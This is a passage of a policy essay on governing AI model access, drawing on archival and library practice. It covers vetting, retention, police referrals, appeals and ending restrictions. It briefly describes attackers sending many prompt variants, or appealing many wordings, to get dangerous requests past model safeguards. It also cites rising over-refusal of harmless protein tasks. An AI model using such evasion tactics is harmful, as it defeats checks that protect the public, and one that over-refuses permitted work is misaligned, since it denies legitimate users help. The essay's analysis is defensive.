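A sponsor could replace an employer in many cases. A university laboratory or hospital could agree to supervise an independent scientist's project and take responsibility for it. Secure data services already accredit researchers individually after a training course, and a developer could accept a similar qualification as part of an application. Applicants should have several possible sponsors, and neither the government nor the developer should control them all. Otherwise, the sponsor's letter would work like the one that Soviet readers needed.

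In computer security, an independent researcher can offer other evidence of her intentions. She can show that a system's owner has hired her to test it, or point to flaws that she found and reported responsibly. When Anthropic restored Fable, it opened a programme through which security researchers could report ways round the model's safeguards. A good record in such a programme is better evidence of a researcher's intentions than a company email address.

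Some applicants will still have nobody to vouch for them. They should get everything in the public tier and be told clearly what they would need to get more. Being refused help with troubleshooting work on dangerous viruses hurts them less than it seems to, because a person without access to a suitable laboratory couldn't safely do the experiment anyway.

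## Keeping records of use without exposing readers

An archivist would see the missing list of what Sandy Berger read as a reason to keep better records of who sees restricted material. A public librarian would be more wary, because a list of what someone has read can get them into trouble.

The International Council on Archives tells archives to record every request for restricted material, including who made it, what review followed and the outcome. Only staff can see this record. Data protection law may limit how long archives keep the details a reader gave to prove their identity. The archive keeps its file on the decision permanently, but may have to leave out the name of the reader whose request led to the material's release.

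The American Library Association's code of ethics protects each user's "right to privacy and confidentiality with respect to information sought or received", and many libraries do this by keeping as few records as they can. Their computers link a borrower to a book while it is on loan and delete the link when it comes back, so the library then has no record of the loan to give the police, even under a court order.

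Archivists and librarians need records for different reasons. An archivist may have to trace a missing page or a leaked name to one of a few readers, whereas a library mainly needs to get its books back. An AI model serves both kinds of reader. Someone who asks it how vaccines work is like a library borrower, and a technician approved for detailed help with a dangerous virus is more like a reader of closed files.

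### Where the librarians' rule came from

The association had already told librarians in its 1939 code to treat private information about readers as confidential. In 1970, US Treasury agents asked several public libraries who had borrowed books on explosives. Librarians in Milwaukee refused to say until the city's lawyers advised that the records were public. In January 1971, the association adopted a fuller policy, advising libraries to keep borrowing records confidential and release them only under a court order or similar legal process.

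The agents had no particular suspect, so their request would have marked anyone who had borrowed certain chemistry books as a possible bomber.

Florida passed the first state law protecting library records in 1978. Daignault, Lim and Ferri (the EveryLibrary Institute's *The Political Librarian*, 2026) found such laws in every state except Kentucky and Hawaii, where official legal opinions give similar guidance. Libraries can generally release records with the reader's written consent or in response to a subpoena, warrant or court order. Several states also let parents see a child's records. Arkansas protects records of loans, database searches and questions to reference staff, and Arizona protects records of e-books.

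These laws are poorly suited to AI. A reader in Arkansas who asks a librarian about explosives has legal protection, but if she types the same question into a commercial chatbot on the library's computer, the company may keep her words, and the police could ask the company for them rather than the library. The American Library Association advises libraries to find out whether an AI supplier logs prompts and how long it keeps them, and to delay or refuse a product if they can't tell.

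### The FBI and library records

In the 1970s and 1980s, the FBI ran the Library Awareness Program. Agents visited scientific and technical libraries, mainly in New York, and asked staff to look out for readers who might be Soviet spies and report what they were reading. In 1987 two agents approached a clerk at Columbia University. Paula Kaufman, a senior librarian there, refused to cooperate, and the programme soon became public. Many librarians pointed out that the material was unclassified and open to anyone.

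The FBI had some grounds for concern. In 1986 it had arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations, who had paid a student to collect technical material, some of it from libraries. That case depended on the student, who was working with the FBI, rather than on a librarian's report. There is little public evidence that the library visits caught anyone. Documents released in 1989 showed that the FBI had also run checks on 266 people connected with criticism of the programme.

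The dispute returned with the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court to order any organisation to hand over "any tangible things", including books and records, for a terrorism or espionage investigation. The recipient couldn't tell the reader. Some libraries put up warning signs, and others deleted records sooner or shredded sign-up sheets for their computers. Holt accepted that some of the September 2001 hijackers had used library computers for email, but argued that the government already had the information it needed and had failed to connect it. This point can also support monitoring, since analysts use records to make such connections.

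In September 2003 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, disclosed that the FBI had not yet used section 215. The Justice Department's inspector general later found no section 215 order for library records between 2002 and 2005. So the librarians had overestimated how often the FBI was using it on libraries, though secrecy had left them no way to know.

The FBI could also demand records without a judge's approval, by sending a national security letter. In 2005 it sent one to a group of Connecticut libraries, asking who had used a library computer during one 45-minute period. Four librarians sued, and a gag order kept them from speaking publicly while Congress debated whether to renew the act. In 2006 the government dropped the gag order and then the demand. The librarians' strongest objection was that the FBI had not gone to a judge, who might well have approved a request so much narrower than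 the Treasury's in 1970.

### What AI developers keep

AI developers keep far more records of use than libraries do, partly because users want to return to old conversations. The table lists the main retention periods in the two companies' policies.

| Service | What the developer keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude consumer plans, if the user allows training | Chats without identifying details | Up to 5 years |
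| Claude consumer plans, if an automated system flags a violation | Chats; safety scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
| Anthropic's most capable models, for businesses | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI's API | Monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers | Usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API with approved zero retention | No prompts or answers, with narrow exceptions | Not applicable |

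The consumer retention periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* The gap between two years for flagged chats and seven for their scores is a problem. After the company deletes a chat, it may still hold a score that marks the user as a suspected rule-breaker, with no conversation left to check it against. Deleting both together would be fairer.

A court can also override a retention policy. In 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted for months and affected people who had nothing to do with the case. Librarians avoid this risk by not keeping the record.

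### When a person reads the chat

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for violence and other misuse. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. If the systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it with the surrounding messages and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

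OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police after a user it had not reported killed eight people. In February 2026 the 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then five children and a teacher at a school. DW reported that OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months earlier but had not told the police, because it judged that the activity fell short of its threshold. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it would refer the same account under its new rules.

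OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no figures for earlier quarters, arrests or mistaken reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The periods differ, and one request may cover several people, but OpenAI now seems to volunteer information about its users at least as often as governments demand their conversations. Librarians normally wait for a court order before they hand over information about readers.

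Two cases show what can happen after a referral. A Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. In Florida, a 25-year-old told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article citing USA Today, reports that he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The woman had also saved many threatening messages, so the police had evidence beyond the chats.

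In the Florida case, police received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and the farmer's lawyer says the same happened in Brazil. Archivists warn against redaction that misleads in this way. An investigator needs the replies to tell whether a user was rehearsing a murder, writing fiction or answering a model's leading questions. A developer that reports someone should send both sides of the relevant exchange.

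Anthropic also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

People who might hurt themselves get different treatment. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring these cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. That seems right, since someone who fears a police visit may stop talking about suicide.

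The threshold for violence also works poorly for biology. A plan to make a pathogen could take months and not look imminent until it was too late to stop. Developers need a separate rule for the few subjects where preparation itself is dangerous.

### Why one question is not enough

The best argument for keeping conversations is that a series of questions can reveal a purpose that no single question would. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each might look like an ordinary request, but together they are obviously an attack.

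Suppose an automated system is only as accurate as the invented interviewer at the reference desk, catching 80% of attackers and wrongly suspecting 5% of harmless people, but flags people only after three suspicious questions. If its errors are independent, it will flag about 13 of the 100,000 harmless people and two or three of the five attackers. About one in six of the people flagged is an attacker, compared with one in 1,250 for the interviewer, but the system misses nearly half of the attackers.

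In practice, errors are correlated, because a virologist or a thriller writer asks alarming questions all the time. If 1,000 of the harmless users are like this, and each of their questions has an even chance of looking suspicious, the system will flag about 125 of these users as well. The proportion of attackers among flagged users then falls to about one in 55. That may be enough to justify having someone read the conversation, but it is not nearly enough to justify calling the police without reading it.

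### Do people stop asking?

Critics of monitoring argue that people who know about it will stop asking about illness, drugs or extremist groups. Daignault and colleagues make this argument about AI in libraries but don't measure the effect. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

Jonathon Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the 2013 news of US government surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method, while views of less alarming articles did not fall similarly. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. After the news, people searched a few per cent less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. People outside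 the United States also searched less for personally sensitive terms. PEN America surveyed more than 500 American writers in 2013, and about one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance.

Interest in terrorism might have fallen for other reasons, and writers who were worried about surveillance were probably more likely to answer a survey about it. All three studies concern government spying during a burst of publicity, so we can't use them to estimate how many people avoid a question because a company keeps chats for 30 days. But all three found signs that people avoid sensitive subjects when they think they're being watched. A developer could measure this effect on its own service by counting harmless questions about sensitive subjects before and after announcing a change in monitoring, without looking at who asked them.

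Data retention has already put businesses off using some AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of these models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt them. After talking to more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced in September that it would develop an alternative. Ordinary users have the same reasons to want privacy, but they don't have lawyers to negotiate for them.

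Whether monitoring is worth this loss depends on the subject. In the invented example where only one model could help, each attacker accounted for £1 million of expected harm a year, and each lost answer cost a legitimate user £20. If monitoring scared off 5% of the 100,000 legitimate users, they would lose £100,000, so a one in ten chance of stopping a single attacker would justify the monitoring. If it scared off a quarter of them, a one in two chance would be enough. The same monitoring would be hard to defend for questions about sexual health or extremist politics, which involve no comparable harm. But people may not know which subjects are monitored, and the Google searches suggest that they become more cautious about private matters too.

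### Possible compromises

A developer could keep named records in its restricted tiers. Archival practice fits best there, because vetted users have already identified themselves and accepted conditions, and they get the most dangerous help. In the public tier, the developer could scan conversations automatically and keep them for longer only when it finds a specific sign of serious harm. If it kept nothing from that tier, it would miss cases like the Florida threats, which came from an ordinary ChatGPT user.

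Short retention limits what a thief, a curious employee or a court can get, but also what a monitor can see. The farmer's alleged threats stretched over two months, so under a 30-day limit the earliest would have been deleted before the last arrived, unless something had flagged them.

One way round this is to keep a short note instead of the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", brief factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious risk arises. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the size of the gain is unclear. The notes averaged 4.34 out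 of 5 for factual accuracy, so a false note could still lead the model to treat someone as a risk for no reason. OpenAI has not yet extended them to biology or computer security.

Archivists limit access to records by need, and Anthropic does this well for the business conversations it retains from its most capable models. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. This protects users from prying staff, but not from a court order. Other developers should do the same for consumer chats, where people reveal the most about themselves.

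The most ambitious compromise detects patterns without letting the developer's staff see the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one such system, Private Safety Processing. A business keeps its own conversations, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the business holds. Automated systems look for misuse across many requests and report to OpenAI only the type and severity of the activity they find. The business gets the full alert and can share the details if it wants to appeal. Anthropic's planned alternative also stores the data in the customer's cloud, but the company still lists 30 days as the default minimum retention period for these models.

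This system should work well when a hospital has one rogue employee, because the hospital can investigate and has good reason to. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, because a front company would receive the alert about its own misuse, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to cut it off without reading the content. OpenAI therefore reserves the right, after written notice, to keep and read flagged content from particular customers to investigate a severe risk. That exception is reasonable if it stays rare, and OpenAI should publish how often it is used. The system also has no obvious equivalent for someone using ChatGPT at home, who has no security department to receive the alert.

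None of these compromises settles what a developer should do if the police ask for a list of everyone who has inquired about explosives, as the Treasury agents asked of librarians in 1970. Librarians would have had to search loan records by hand, but a company with searchable logs could produce the list in minutes. OpenAI (2026) releases user data to governments only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A developer should go further and challenge any demand for everyone who asked about a subject, rather than for the records of a particular suspect, because nearly everyone on the list would be harmless.

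## Recording, appealing and ending a restriction

Archives record their own decisions as well as their readers' requests. A reader who objects to a closure needs to know the reason for it, and so does an archivist who has to reconsider it twenty years later. AI developers need similar records, because some of their rules about dangerous answers will be wrong from the start and others will go out of date.

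### The archivists' procedure

When an archive has enough staff, a second archivist makes the final decision on each closure. The International Council on Archives lets archivists skip this step if a well-established precedent covers the material, but a supervisor must still confirm the decision.

The archivist then puts the working papers, a copy of the withdrawal sheet and the redacted copy in a control file. After a difficult decision, it is useful to put full and redacted copies of the document in a precedent file for training staff. Both files contain restricted information, so only staff who need them can see them. The reader who asked for the material gets a written decision that explains as much of the reason as the archive safely can and how to appeal.

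Someone who did not make the original decision hears the appeal. For government records, the reader may then be able to appeal to an independent tribunal. The archive should publish a timetable for appeals. After a final decision, it may refuse to review the same item again for a set period, such as two years. If an appeal succeeds, archivists re-examine other closures they made on similar grounds.

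When a restriction ends, staff restore any title they had altered and record why they released the material, when, and on whose authority.

An AI developer can't keep a control file for every refusal, since a widely used model may refuse thousands of requests an hour. Together, those files would also form a list of people who had asked about alarming subjects. Instead, the developer should keep one file for each rule. It would describe the questions the rule restricts, the harm they could cause, the evidence for that harm, the effect on similar harmless questions, and what would end the restriction. The developer would keep a user's conversation for this purpose only if the user appealed.

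A second reviewer should check each rule before it takes effect. Archivists keep reviewers away from readers to prevent leaks, but a developer also has to worry about incentives. Neither sales staff nor the rule's author should make the final decision. Sales staff want to loosen a rule that annoys a large customer, while the author has a reason to keep it strict, since they may be blamed for a disaster but not for a failed vaccine project.

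### How often appeals succeed

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) hears appeals from people who want US agencies to declassify particular documents. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council. The CIA joins when an appeal involves its information. The table combines figures from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) with later figures from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supports the panel.

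| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| Financial year 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| Financial year 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| Financial year 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

Over the long run, the panel has released three-quarters of the documents it has reviewed, in whole or in part. Its members are government officials, many from departments with secrets of their own, so an appeals body can find a great deal of unnecessary restriction without being hostile to secrecy. Majority voting helps because no agency can block a release alone, although its head can appeal to the president.

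These figures don't show that three-quarters of all American secrets are unnecessary. A partial release may add only a few lines. Some documents were probably sensitive when the agency refused them and became harmless while the appeal was pending. Appellants also choose which documents to appeal, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a small group of researchers and historians had filed most of the appeals. Between 2015 and 2019, the three most successful appellants obtained at least part of 363 of the 412 documents they appealed.

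Appeals to an AI developer would have the same bias. Professional biologists would appeal a refusal, while students would mostly give up, so the developer should also check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

The panel's main weakness is delay. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, when it received 60 new appeals and decided 24. Staff asked people with waiting appeals whether they were still interested, and nobody wanted to withdraw. In the 2024 financial year, the panel decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a ruling and received 34, which cut the backlog by 24 to about 1,200. At that rate, clearing it would take 50 years. On 31 August 2026, according to ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026*, the panel released 38 documents from the files of an assistant to longtime FBI head J. Edgar Hoover. Judging by its number, 2008-026, the appeal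 had waited 18 years.

More than half of the pending appeals were filed because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under procedures that ISOO (2026) issued on 17 August, the panel can send these cases back to the agencies. But an agency that failed to answer a request within a year then gets another year, so some appellants will leave the panel's queue only to wait in the agency's again.

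The new procedures handle precedent better. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised the panel's fairness but found that its rulings had little effect on how some agencies behaved. Agencies must now write each ruling into their own secrecy guides and tell the panel about other pending cases the ruling might affect. An AI developer could apply a successful appeal much faster by correcting a classifier for every user at once. It would first need to rerun its tests on dangerous questions, because a change that helps an antivenom researcher might also help a poisoner.

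The American rules also forbid officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Developers should adopt the same prohibitions, because a company could easily describe a commercial secret or an embarrassing flaw in its model as a safety risk.

### Secret withdrawals from the National Archives

Nobody can appeal against a restriction they don't know about. In December 2005, the historian Matthew Aid wrote to the US National Archives, concerned about records that agencies had removed from its open shelves, and he later supplied 15 examples. The resulting audit by the Information Security Oversight Office found that ten separate searches had led to the 25,315 withdrawals described earlier. The National Archives had made classified agreements with the CIA and the Air Force about some of these searches. All three later accepted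 that they should never have classified the agreements.

The overall result, with 64% of the sample clearly justified and 24% clearly not, hides large differences between the searches.

| Search | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Clearly justified | Questionable | Clearly unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
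| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, files that a researcher had copied online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 24% is a poor estimate of the share of all withdrawals that were clearly unjustified. The Air Force made 70% of the withdrawals but supplied only 30% of the sample. Weighting each search in the table by its size lowers the estimate to about 12%. The emergency agency's 134 records also raise the sample figure, because the auditors counted them all as unjustified on procedural grounds. The agency had properly released them in 1994, and the rules in 2002 did not let it make them secret again, whatever they contained.

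However, the auditors counted a withdrawal as justified if any part of the record was still secret. Their count of justified withdrawals therefore includes many that removed far more than necessary. By the time of the audit, agencies had reached decisions on 466 of the Kennedy Library's records and reopened 423 of them at least in part.

The CIA's treatment of the State Department files was the least defensible. The agency reviewed the first batch of records it had picked out and proposed closing fewer than 1% completely and releasing 32% in full. It then withheld the whole batch and, as cover, about the same number of unclassified records.

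A rule adopted in 2003 should have prevented some of this. It let an agency make a properly released record secret again only if the agency's head or deputy head decided so in writing, the information was reasonably recoverable, and the agency promptly told the oversight office. Before the audit, no agency had reported a case. Afterwards, the agencies agreed to tell the public when they withdrew records and how many. The National Archives' *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* lists the numbers by agency and quarter.

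An AI developer can make the same kind of withdrawal by updating a model. Claude Opus's refusal rate on harmless protein tasks more than doubled between two versions, and a laboratory might discover such a change only when its work stopped. With each update, a developer should publish which subjects it has restricted further, who approved the change, and how refusal rates changed on a fixed set of harmless questions. It should also ask whether the information can still be taken back, because refusing to repeat an answer that thousands of users have already saved achieves little.

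### What a refused user can do

OpenAI's terms for trusted access in biology describe no way to appeal and let the company end a customer's access without a refund, "in its sole discretion". OpenAI needs to be able to act quickly, since someone who stole a laboratory's password could do a lot of damage in the days a hearing would take. But it could suspend access immediately and hear the customer's objection afterwards, so the need for speed doesn't justify having no hearing.

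A fair procedure would give the laboratory a reason within a day or two and a review by someone who was not involved in the suspension. A member of the public who is mistakenly refused once loses less, but there are far more such people, so most of their appeals have to take little work to handle.

The table sketches how a developer might deal with both groups. All its volumes and response times are illustrative. In this example, a model refuses a million requests a month under its biology rules, and users appeal 1% of the refusals.

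| Stage | Who decides | Cases per month | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | A slower model that reads the whole request and any attached files | 10,000 | 1 minute |
| Human review | A trained reviewer who did not write the rule | 2,000 | 3 working days |
| Panel | Three specialists, including two from outside the company | 60 | 20 working days |
| Suspended organisation | A senior reviewer who was not involved in the suspension | 20 | 2 working days |

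If a human review takes 20 minutes, the second stage takes about 670 hours a month. The panel takes another 360 hours if each member spends two hours on a case, and the suspensions take 100 hours at five hours each. Ten people each working 120 hours a month on cases could do all of this, and a large developer could easily afford to employ them.

Appeal rates are hard to predict. The US Defense Department processed 57,662 freedom-of-information requests in the 2024 financial year and received 1,105 appeals, or about 1.9% (Blutstein, 2025, in *FOIA News*). People who have waited months for a government file have more reason to appeal than someone who has just typed a question, but a button under each refusal would make appealing much easier. OGIS, the US office that mediates freedom-of-information disputes, handled 6,061 cases in the 2025 financial year. It started or acknowledged 90% of its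 cases within 10 days and closed 99% within 90 days (OGIS, 2026). Mediation is simpler than judging a virology protocol, but a public body can evidently handle thousands of cases without ISCAP's delays.

Missing the deadline for deciding an appeal should have a consequence. The model could then answer if the question is about ordinary biology. For the few questions closest to a mass-casualty weapon, the refusal would stand and the case would go straight to the panel.

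An appeal also gives an attacker another chance. If the automatic recheck wrongly allows 2% of dangerous requests, and its errors are independent, someone who appeals 50 different wordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The developer should limit how many appeals each user can make and allow only human reviewers to overturn refusals in the most dangerous class. Reviewers should consider only whether the model misjudged the request.

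### When a restriction should end

Even a restriction that survives every appeal may later become unnecessary. American rules limit secrecy for historically valuable records to 25 years by default. An agency that wants to keep a record secret for longer has to make the case for it and get special approval, then do so again at 50 and 75 years.

Twenty-five years is far too long for AI, where a capability can go from remarkable to ordinary within months. A developer could review every restriction after six months, and most would lapse unless someone renewed them with fresh reasons. But a method may still be dangerous at that point, so restrictions on the worst hazards should not lapse automatically.

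The natural time to end a restriction on information about a software flaw is after people have installed the fix. If a flaw affects a million computers and owners update 90% of them within a month, 100,000 are still exposed. The model could help verified owners of affected systems immediately and explain the attack to everyone else once few important systems remained exposed.

A restriction may also lose its purpose if an open-weight model gives equally good help. Under American rules, a leak does not automatically declassify information, but an official who wants to keep leaked information classified beyond 25 years has to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Likewise, a developer that keeps refusing after equal help appears elsewhere should have to explain what the refusal still prevents. Developers usually could not justify a broad restriction this way, but they might justify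 a narrow one because it burdens legitimate users so little.

### The unpublished discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies revealed that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". These systems keep messages secret and prove who sent them. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*).

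The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Anthropic had published a different result two days before the agencies' warning, after showing it to the government and outside cryptographers. It concerned a theoretical quantum attack on the newer systems and had no practical effect on current security. Publishing it let other experts examine it at little risk. Publishing a working attack on systems people use every day would be much riskier, so it was reasonable for the companies and agencies to treat the two differently.

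Withholding also hinders defenders less here than it usually does, because organisations can switch to replacement systems without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Whitehouse said these replacements already protect about 70% of British internet traffic.

The replacement deadlines suggest when the details might become safe to publish. Britain wants its highest-priority systems changed by the end of 2030. For its most important systems, the US government has set deadlines of 2030 for protecting keys and 2031 for digital signatures. Its deadline for finishing the whole move is 2035.

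However, replacing a system does not protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's file in 2029 using a system that the discovery weakens, and replaces the system in 2030. If the companies publish the method in 2031, anyone who copied the encrypted file can try to read it. A weakness in digital signatures is less dangerous after replacement, because a forged signature is of little use once systems stop accepting the old kind. The release date should therefore depend on which kind of system is affected and how long its old messages need to stay private.

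Other researchers, or other companies' models, may find the same weakness sooner. If the chance of this were 30% a year (a figure invented for illustration), it would be 76% over the four years to the end of 2030. The holders should prepare a full public explanation now and release it as soon as there is good evidence that attackers have the method. The companies also need to test whether their public models can work out the method on request, since withholding a paper achieves little if a customer can get a model to reproduce it.

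The partial announcement caused problems of its own. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by 5 December. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies then had to reassure people, though *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they still recommended a faster move to the new systems.

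Naming the affected algorithm would have shown attackers where to look. But officials could have said on the first day that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's published work, which would have prevented some of the confusion. A public notice for such a case should work like an archive's withdrawal sheet. It would list who is withholding the result, who has checked it, what would lead to publication, and when someone outside the companies and agencies will next review the decision.

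### Hazards with no natural end

Peterson's principle that no restriction lasts forever can't guarantee the release of dangerous pathogen methods, because nobody can replace the human immune system the way engineers can replace a weak encryption system. The principle can still require regular review of these restrictions.

Some events should bring the review forward, such as a vaccine or treatment becoming widely available, experiments showing that the method does not work, or equally good instructions spreading so far that refusal no longer stops anyone. None of these should lift the restriction automatically. A vaccine that protects people in rich countries, for example, may not have reached everyone else.

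A restriction that may last for decades also has to be narrow, because its costs add up. In the earlier invented example, where only one model could help, each refused question cost a legitimate user £20. Over 25 years, refusing all 100,000 questions each year would cost £50 million, while refusing only the 2,000 most detailed would cost £1 million.

A different specialist should carry out each review, so that one cautious reviewer can't keep a restriction in place indefinitely. The specialist should start from the evidence in the control file and record what new finding would justify a different decision. If the developer closes or sells the model, the file should pass to whoever takes over the restriction, since they would need it to defend the restriction or lift it safely.
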